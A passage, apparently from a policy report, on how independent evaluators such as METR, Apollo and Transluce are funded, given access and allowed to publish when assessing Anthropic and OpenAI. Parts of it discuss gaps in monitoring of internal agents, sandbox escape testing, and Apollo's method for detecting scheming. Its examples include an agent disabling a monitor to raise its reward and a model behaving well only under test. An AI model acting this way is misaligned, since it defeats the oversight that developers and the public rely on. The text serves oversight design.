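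Those are good reasons to reject someone, but a developer could also use the screening to keep out a person who had embarrassed it before. Outsiders would notice this only if the evaluating organization published how many of its staff the developer had rejected and why. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for further access and OpenAI's answers, and could do the same for rejections of its staff.

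Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate fund administrator, rather than the developer, assign the work, by rotation or competition among qualified evaluators. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

### Job moves and the one-year rule

An evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found this in METR's own disclosures. On a standard checklist, METR had correctly answered no to the question of whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. The question also does not cover people who recently left a developer. A former OpenAI employee worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's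 checklist does not show the earlier job. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Banking and accounting have dealt with this problem for longer, and both restrict job moves for a year. In the United States, a federal examiner who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in the post may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving. Someone who breaks the rule risks a ban from banking of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. In accounting, the penalty falls on the firm, which may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. The lead audit partner must also hand over to someone else after five years.

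Auditors and bank examiners also face limits on their financial interests. Members of an audit team and their immediate families may not own shares in the company they audit. It can be a crime for a bank examiner to accept a loan from a bank they examine, although the law makes exceptions for ordinary credit cards and home mortgages.

AI evaluators could adopt the limits on shares immediately, but copying the examiners' one-year bar would be harder. California, where many developers and evaluators have offices, voids most contracts that stop a person from taking a job, so a legislature would probably have to create the bar. The accounting version is easier to adopt voluntarily because it restricts the organisation instead of the worker. An evaluator could promise not to assess a developer for a year after one of its assessors took a senior job there. It could also require staff to report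 job talks at once and leave the assessment. Such rules could make it harder to recruit in a field with few qualified people, some of whom may refuse evaluation work if it keeps them from taking better-paid jobs.

### Friends, shared offices and small teams

Because few people are qualified, friendships between evaluators and developers' staff are also hard to avoid. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. People in the two groups know one another and often hold similar views about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things. Working inside a developer brings evaluators even closer to its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR's team company equipment and workspace.

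Employment records and donor lists do not show friendships, so evaluators have to declare them. An evaluator should not assess work led by a partner, housemate or recent manager. For weaker ties, a second reviewer from outside the same circle is more realistic than a ban. The Forum's letter recommends that developers bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. This would also make shared assumptions easier to spot.

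A small team also depends on the developer because it has no time to check most of what the developer tells it. A report that rests mainly on interviews and the company's own summaries is a sign of this dependence. The team can limit the damage by stating which evidence it examined itself and drawing no conclusions about the rest. It can also take on a narrower question, such as whether one monitoring system works, instead of judging the whole company.

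### AEF-1 and Transluce's policy

The checklist in the METR case, which evaluators fill in, is part of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and must clearly disclose potential conflicts that bear on each evaluation.

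Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 is long but leaves out safeguards that are routine in medical research. Besides the question about jobs, it does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has invested in the company, and the company offers the founder a job during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch these conflicts.

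AEF-1's general duty covers any relevant conflict, so an honest evaluator would still have to report conflicts that the checklist misses. But the checklist matters most when an evaluator wants to disclose as little as possible, and its questions are too narrow for that case. Asking about jobs, consulting and discussions about possible employment over the previous four years would fix the worst gaps.

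Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* follows AEF-1 and gives figures for the organization's funding. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, but the policy allows them if Transluce discloses the payment. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and owns no shares in developers. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse or dependant, may not evaluate that developer's systems.

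The disclosure is useful because it reveals a problem the policy permits. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, provided 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue, and Transluce is now assessing OpenAI. That doesn't show that its work is biased, but OpenAI could raise it in response to harsh findings. The policy also counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would not include a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a week earlier.

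### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role to bank supervision. A few days later Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and financially entangled with it, and that it had no authority over the company.

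The evidence for the charge of closeness comes from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The disclosure does not show that any METR assessor had ties that close to anyone at Anthropic, but it is enough to justify asking each assessor. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria do not cover friendships, so meeting them would not settle the matter.

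Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees for METR and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them evaluate models. METR lists 25 technical staff, so "tiny" seems unfair, though some of them do other research. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and that difference in size still undermines any claim that METR supervises the company as a whole. It matters less for METR's narrower work, since a single tester found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems within three weeks.

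On the financial charge, Gyges points out that free tokens have a cash value, possibly many millions of dollars. METR cannot pay salaries with them, and with $71 million in new commitments it would probably survive without them. But it uses them in much of its work, so under Anthropic's own criteria it is fair to ask whether METR's operations depend on the company. METR could address this for public models by paying the normal price, but it cannot buy access to unreleased ones.

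The other part concerns donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million through a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof. A more direct link is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists as a supporter. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. METR's ban on gifts from company employees does not cover investors, who may have more to lose from a bad report.

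A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, thinks critics should stop inferring harm from personal connections and look at what evaluators do. By that standard, the concessions in the *Frontier Risk Report* are better evidence than any donor list, and they support Gyges's last charge, that METR stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR has never claimed more, and in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". It has since taken on a larger role but gained no legal powers. METR can find and report faults, which is valuable, but Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was wrong.

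### Government testers

Replacing private evaluators with officials would not guarantee independence. The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's work may be rigorous but is not independent of industry. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In May 2026, the White House was also considering a working group in which executives would help design the review of their own models.

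Hatheway doesn't show that industry pressure changed any of CAISI's results. But a voluntary agreement gives a developer the same leverage over a public tester as it has over METR, regardless of who pays the staff. The government also recruits from the same small pool, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A legal right to test models would make officials more independent, as would the one-year bar that already applies to bank examiners.

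### Four ways to pay a team of ten

Suppose a country wants a permanent team of ten to assess one frontier developer. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with top AI companies, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. These facts suggest the scale, but the figures that follow are invented.

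| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Eight evaluators at $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| A manager and a lawyer at $250,000 | $0.5 million |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $0.7 million |
| Model use and computing | $1.4 million |
| Office, secure devices and travel | $0.5 million |
| Insurance and legal defence | $0.3 million |
| A year's pay for one leaver who may not yet join the developer | $0.4 million |
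| **Total** | **$7.0 million** |

If the developer provides model use and computing for free, it covers a fifth of the team's budget, even if someone else pays all the salaries. Whom the team has to worry about depends on where the rest of the money comes from.

| Who pays | How the money arrives | Whom the team depends on | What reduces the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | One contract, renewed each year | The developer, which can end the whole $7 million | Several years' payment in advance |
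| A pooled levy | Five developers pay by revenue; the largest pays $2.8 million | The fund's administrator, and legislators whom the industry lobbies | Fees set by law, and an administrator with no industry members |
| Philanthropy | Three foundations give $3 million, $2.5 million and $1.5 million | The largest donor, whose exit would remove 43% of the budget | Long grants, a cap on each donor's share, and disclosure of donors' investments |
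| The state | A yearly appropriation | The government of the day | A budget for several years and legal protection from dismissal |

The levy is the best of the four options for a permanent team, because developers provide the money but cannot withdraw it. Kalkar and colleagues model theirs on the board that oversees American audit firms, which collects compulsory fees from listed companies and can take legal action against those that do not pay. They would also keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, so that nobody could block a repeat test by refusing to fund it. State funding is nearly as good, but government pay rules could make it unworkable. A salary cap of $200,000 would save $1.6 million on the eight evaluators but might leave the team unable to hire them.

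A levy needs a law, which may take years. Philanthropy can pay in the meantime, and METR's $71 million would fund this team for about a decade. A developer that wants to pay could put five years of funding, or $35 million, into a trust that it cannot revoke. Meta set up a similar trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, with an initial $130 million meant to last six years. The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, and the evaluators would likewise begin to depend on the developer again as their money ran down.

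## Agreeing what the overseers can see

Evaluators with secure funding still need the developer to give them access. What they can learn depends on an access agreement, which the two sides usually negotiate before the work starts, when the evaluators know least about what they will need. Charnock and colleagues write that, on access, the agreement has to settle what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they have access, when they have it and which security rules they follow.

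### What the evaluators examine

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examining a developer's internal use of AI cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls that limit what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models themselves. Evaluating alignment means checking whether the models deceive, cheat or pursue their own goals at any stage of development.

A narrower scope can miss a serious fault. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But the monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who checked only the overall percentage would have been reassured. The evaluator also needs to check what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, because the monitor is of little use if a later filter discards its warning or nobody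 reads it in time. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively tested the human-review stage of its own system.

Controls such as sandboxes matter when monitoring fails. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents work in sandboxes. An evaluator could ask why the others don't, and have a capable model try to break out of the sandboxes the company actually uses.

This minimum scope leaves out the protection of model weights and any future promise to slow down, which Charnock and colleagues would add later. A developer could therefore accept the full minimum without giving anyone a way to check the promise at the centre of Amodei's plan.

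### Access equal to a colleague's

Evaluators need to learn from systems, staff and documents, because each can reveal errors in the others. Suppose a policy document requires the strongest monitor for every agent that can reach model weights. An evaluator runs a test agent and finds that some traffic from these agents goes to a weaker monitor. An engineer then explains that a team asked for an exemption during a busy week and nobody ended it. The evaluator needed the test to discover that the policy wasn't being followed, and the engineer to learn that the exemption had been deliberate.

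Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Under their proposal, if evaluators ask for more, the developer should provide it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them the reason. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for much the same, but compares evaluators with the company's "highly privileged employees" and makes an exception for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

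The standard is useful because the developer has already decided that someone needs this access to judge the risks, so it can't easily argue that an evaluator doing the same job needs less. But if a company keeps its own risk team away from an awkward project, evaluators with equal access won't see it either. Employees also learn a great deal by asking colleagues and reading other teams' discussions, so an evaluator who has the same passwords but no colleagues to talk to has much less than equal access.

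### How long and when

An assessment can have a fixed length, a flexible one or no end date. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Developers change their models so often that a finding can be out of date within weeks, and a three-week visit once a year would cover about 6% of the year. Evaluators who stay can see whether a repair still works after the next change. When something goes wrong, they already know the systems and have signed the legal agreements.

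Continuous presence also costs the developer more, because it has to provide engineers, lawyers and security staff for as long as the evaluators remain. The evaluators see more of the developer's secrets, and those who stay permanently at one company can't test models elsewhere.

The case for keeping evaluators on site continuously is stronger at a developer that runs thousands of internal agents, and rotating the team would reduce the risk that evaluators grow too friendly with their hosts. Where continuous presence is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic visits of flexible length. A fixed end date can cut off the most useful part of an inquiry. For example, METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack needed six days on site instead of the planned two.

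Timing also affects what evaluators find. If the developer chooses the dates, it can pick a quiet period or fix problems first. Regular visits prevent it from postponing indefinitely, but staff can still prepare. Unannounced checks deal with both problems, and they are much easier for a team that already works on site.

### The arrangements made in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give overseers very different amounts of access. METR ran a one-person pilot at Anthropic in March, which found gaps in monitoring, and had a team of six there in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

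OpenAI announced four separate arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement give further terms for those two organisations. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for METR and for Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model as it works).

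| Arrangement | People and length | What they may see | Who decides on further requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Part of the systems that monitor and secure internal agents | Anthropic, which hosted the pilot voluntarily |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Six people, ongoing | Nearly everything open to Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Anthropic, which can also withdraw the access |
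| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | At first, selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; approved staff | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI, though Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
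| METR at OpenAI | METR staff; the first phase covers one training run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, who will publish findings as the work progresses | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire and OpenAI, which agree the scope |

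If Apollo's team works full time, it will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, while METR's March pilot at Anthropic took three. That would be a large increase in outside scrutiny within a year. METR's first phase at OpenAI is narrow but valuable because it concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can also sample the run and choose what to search for in the samples, so OpenAI is less able to show it only the best results.

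Goodfire's work is the least like oversight. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned the idea down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check on the company.

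Transluce's right of appeal is worth copying. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can go from its contact person to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee could still side with the company, but its members would know what the evaluators had asked to see.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

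In September, Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). When the agreements followed in November, Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

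Several critics reached the same conclusion about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

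OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for judging its safety claims.

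Ahmad's description may be accurate, but it does not match what Altman promised. An employee does not get a list of approved colleagues, and OpenAI's own partner has written that its access falls short. The November terms therefore do not keep the pledge, although they could be a step towards it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The terms they agree on will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than further statements about the pilots.

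Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise. METR used its new position to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Testing a developer's own claims

Access alone does not produce a finding. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with a specific safety claim by the developer, then looking for evidence that would confirm or refute it. The paper proposes this method for one kind of danger, scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals.

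Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims before it can safely continue:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
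- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Small changes in wording can make a claim easier to satisfy. In the terms for the OpenAI pilot, the second claim is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognised every test and behaved well only during tests would satisfy this wording despite having the tendency that Apollo's original wording rules out.

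The claim about training, which Apollo words as "Subversion was not incentivized during training," illustrates the whole method. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts millions of tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The claim is false if attempts that involved subversion earned high scores. This could happen by accident. For example, a developer might ask an agent to make some software run faster and score it only on speed. The agent could then raise its score by switching off a monitoring program that was slowing the software down.

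Much of the evidence is no longer in the finished product. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) lists what an outsider could examine: checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, the training tasks, the scores, the example data and the company's response to warning signs. The assessor would search the attempts for subversion, check how the scoring program scored it, and compare early and late checkpoints to see whether it became more common. The company's records would show whether staff noticed and what they did.

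Apollo announced its pilot only in November, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a training run contains 10 million attempts and an assessor examines a random sample of 2,000.

If the sample includes any subversive attempts that earned high scores, the claim is false. If it includes none, the assessor can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 0.15% of all attempts (3 divided by 2,000, by a standard statistical rule), which could still mean up to 15,000 of them in the whole run. The assessor should then report that it found no rewarded subversion and that any remaining amount is probably below 0.15%. If the company chose the sample itself or withheld the scoring code, the assessor should conclude that the claim is unverified.

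Even the 0.15% depends on the assessor recognising subversion when it appears. Charnock and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested its training monitors on known tricks for earning undeserved rewards, the monitors reliably caught about 90% of them. In one trick they missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the scoring model accepted it. A larger sample does not help the assessor find behaviour that its tools cannot detect.

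The main advantage of this method is that a developer has to commit to a claim that could turn out to be false, and the claim remains unproven if the developer withholds evidence. Evaluators also have a good argument for access, since they can name the claim that each document would help them test. But an evaluator who looks only for evidence about agreed claims may miss a problem that no claim covers. Apollo's method needs to leave time for following up surprises, and working inside the company helps most with this.

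### Trade secrets, leaks and lawsuits

Developers have serious reasons to hesitate about giving overseers access. A visitor who reads training code and sits near the research staff can learn how the company solves problems, and that knowledge may be worth more to a competitor than any single document.

The European Central Bank's on-site bank inspections offer one set of safeguards. The bank provides a lockable office with individual workstations, and inspectors have read-only access to the relevant systems. Inspectors follow a scope and timetable set in advance, and outside members of the team sign individual confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's protocols also include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods for assessors.

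Courts have a stricter method for source code, the human-readable text of a program. In patent cases before the federal court for northern California, one company's experts may need to read a rival's code to check whether the rival copied an invention. They read it on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices, may not take copies away, and leave a record of every inspection. If direct competitors can examine each other's code under these rules, an AI developer can hardly argue that there is no safe way to show code to a nonprofit.

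Neither model covers everything evaluators need to do. Read-only access works for a bank's loan records, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can escape a sandbox has to run the agent. Nobody can read a million transcripts at a lawyer's office, so evaluators also need computing power and analysis tools inside the developer's network. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools at OpenAI, so it depends less on software that OpenAI controls.

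Charnock and colleagues would also limit evaluators to the systems their task requires, log their activity, check material before it leaves the building and make them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that these rules could make an evaluator, in some respects, a smaller risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move directly to a rival. The limit on systems could conflict with equal access if the developer defined the task too narrowly. Charnock and colleagues avoid this by tying the limit to what relevant employees can see.

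Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. An evaluator's notes about an AI developer could likewise become evidence in a lawsuit, for example if they showed that a monitor had failed after the company had publicly praised it. The agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer, where the law allows, about any legal demand for their notes, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

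Beyond that, Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything damaging would assure nobody. They also mention exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would also let it leave as soon as the evaluators found something serious.

While assessments remain voluntary, the legal risk falls on the companies that cooperate, because a developer that admits no evaluators creates no notes for a court to demand. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing, and would probably reassure the cooperative companies more than any confidentiality clause.

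### Letting staff speak

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents are out of date, which tests their colleagues distrust and which questions nobody has asked. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. In informal conversation, according to Charnock and colleagues, staff may also mention concerns they have never raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list this among developers' worries about confidentiality, but for an overseer it is one of the best reasons to work on site. An evaluator who could talk freely to OpenAI's staff might have heard the cybersecurity concerns they reportedly had before the Hugging Face attack.

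Employees will not speak freely if they think they could lose their jobs for it. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing information with METR. A company in that position can argue that its staff agreed to keep its secrets, including from outside evaluators, and that employees cannot decide for themselves what to disclose. If it overlooked one unauthorised disclosure, it would struggle more to punish the next, which might go to a competitor. Researchers in that position can argue that informing a safety evaluator is very different from selling secrets to a rival, especially when the company has publicly invited that evaluator to examine its work.

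Which argument is stronger depends on what the researchers shared and what METR already had permission to see. Passing on model weights or a customer's data would justify dismissal at almost any company, but describing a faulty monitor to people whose job was to test monitors would not. Either way, an employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after an accusation involving METR has good reason to avoid talking to METR's staff.

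OpenAI's list of approved employees adds to the problem, because anyone outside it who wants to raise a concern with Apollo must expect the company to find out. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This publication rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken, but the approval rule discourages employees from pointing Apollo to the evidence.

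The Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but its demand for protection against retaliation covers evaluators and does not mention employees. An access agreement should protect both. Under it, the company could let any employee discuss any subject within the evaluators' scope, without prior approval or a manager present, and promise not to punish anyone for doing so. The evaluators would remain bound by confidentiality, so talking to them would not make the information public. The company could exclude a short list of subjects, such as passwords, model weights and customers' data.

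The security rules can undermine such a promise. If evaluators use only company devices and the developer logs everything they do, it can see which employees wrote to the evaluators. Staff therefore need a way to reach the evaluators outside the company's systems, such as a phone number that the evaluators control, and a room where they can talk without signing in.

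## Publishing findings and making the developer act

Evaluators who have seen the evidence and talked to staff still have to publish what they learned, and the developer usually reads it first. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least quarterly, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. Several people can delay or weaken a finding between its first draft and the developer fixing the problem.

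| Step | Who can delay or weaken the finding | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reviews the draft | Its managers and lawyers, by asking for more time or milder wording | The dates of the draft and of publication |
| The developer redacts it | Whoever in the company decides what counts as sensitive | A mark at each cut, with the reason and its effect on the conclusion |
| The evaluators publish | The developer, if the contract lets it withdraw; the evaluators, if they want another invitation | The terms of the contract, and whether earlier reports criticised the same company |
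| The developer replies | Management, by answering in general terms | An answer to each recommendation, with a name and a date |
| The evaluators escalate | The board, by siding with management | A count of the concerns that reached the board and what became of them |
| The developer corrects the fault | Teams with other priorities, or managers who refuse a second test | A statement that the evaluators tested the repair themselves |

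### Time to read the draft

A developer has good reasons to see a draft before publication. The evaluators may have misunderstood a system, and a report on an unfixed security hole would help attackers. OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors include disclosure periods for this purpose.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates findings that justify delaying publication from the rest. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as flaws that are widely agreed to be undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and that have a specific and feasible fix. Most of the problems it studies are behavioural flaws, such as a model being unreliable or bad for its users' wellbeing. These often have no patch to wait for, so a long delay would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

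Without a deadline, a developer can hold up a report for months by asking one question after another. A contract should therefore state the review period in days and let the evaluators publish when it ends.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much a developer can remove from a report without blocking it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 28 person-weeks, roughly nine times as much as METR's March pilot. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice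 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

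Part of the evidence came from an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on its version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmarks alone therefore cannot establish how much progress has accelerated.

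Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check the benchmark part of the case, but METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

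METR's conflicts of interest matter more because so much depends on its judgement. The team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

News coverage could omit even the uncertainty that METR did publish. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes an Associated Press story and gives the pace as around twice that of a year ago, with no range.

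Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the draft contained no finding to redact. Outsiders know about the planned check only because METR mentioned it.

### Whether the redactions were justified

According to METR, Anthropic said it cut confidential details so that they wouldn't help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He conceded that the cuts would make the work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help competitors move faster.

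This is a serious reason, especially for a company whose chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

In September, Cotra (2026) argued for publishing more in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, accepts that outsiders will always have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous team from one that is friendly to the developer. Cotra adds that developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

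Anthropic's reason for removing evidence is fairly strong for the November assessment, because details of what is slowing a training programme could help a rival train faster. It would be much weaker for a report on monitoring, because evidence that a monitor misses certain attacks would mostly help a rival build a better monitor. In either case, a second reviewer bound to secrecy could read the removed evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion, so that readers no longer depend on one team and rivals learn nothing they can use.

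METR's earlier reports lost less to redaction. In its report on four companies' internal agents, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic may have removed so much more from the November assessment because it dealt with the speed of the company's research, which is close to the centre of its business.

### Which redaction terms applied

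On 15 October, three weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic announced terms for METR's embedded team that sounded much more restrictive for the company. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes reported that it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

The November redactions did not follow the narrow rules in that announcement, though a reader who knew about it could easily have assumed they did. METR states at the top of the assessment that Anthropic has the right to redact any non-public information, and it says the same in its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report. The broader terms probably applied because METR had begun the work on 12 August, two months before the announcement.

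The narrower terms may not have saved much of the missing evidence. Anthropic lists commercially sensitive information "like compute or training information" among the things it cannot share publicly. Estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks could fall under that description. A short list of categories limits what a developer can remove only if each category is narrow, so the contract should give examples of both what the developer may remove and what it may not.

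Because Anthropic had no veto, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, including one that Anthropic might have preferred to word differently.

### What readers of the private risk report learned

That conclusion appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published a risk report in August and shown METR a more detailed private version.

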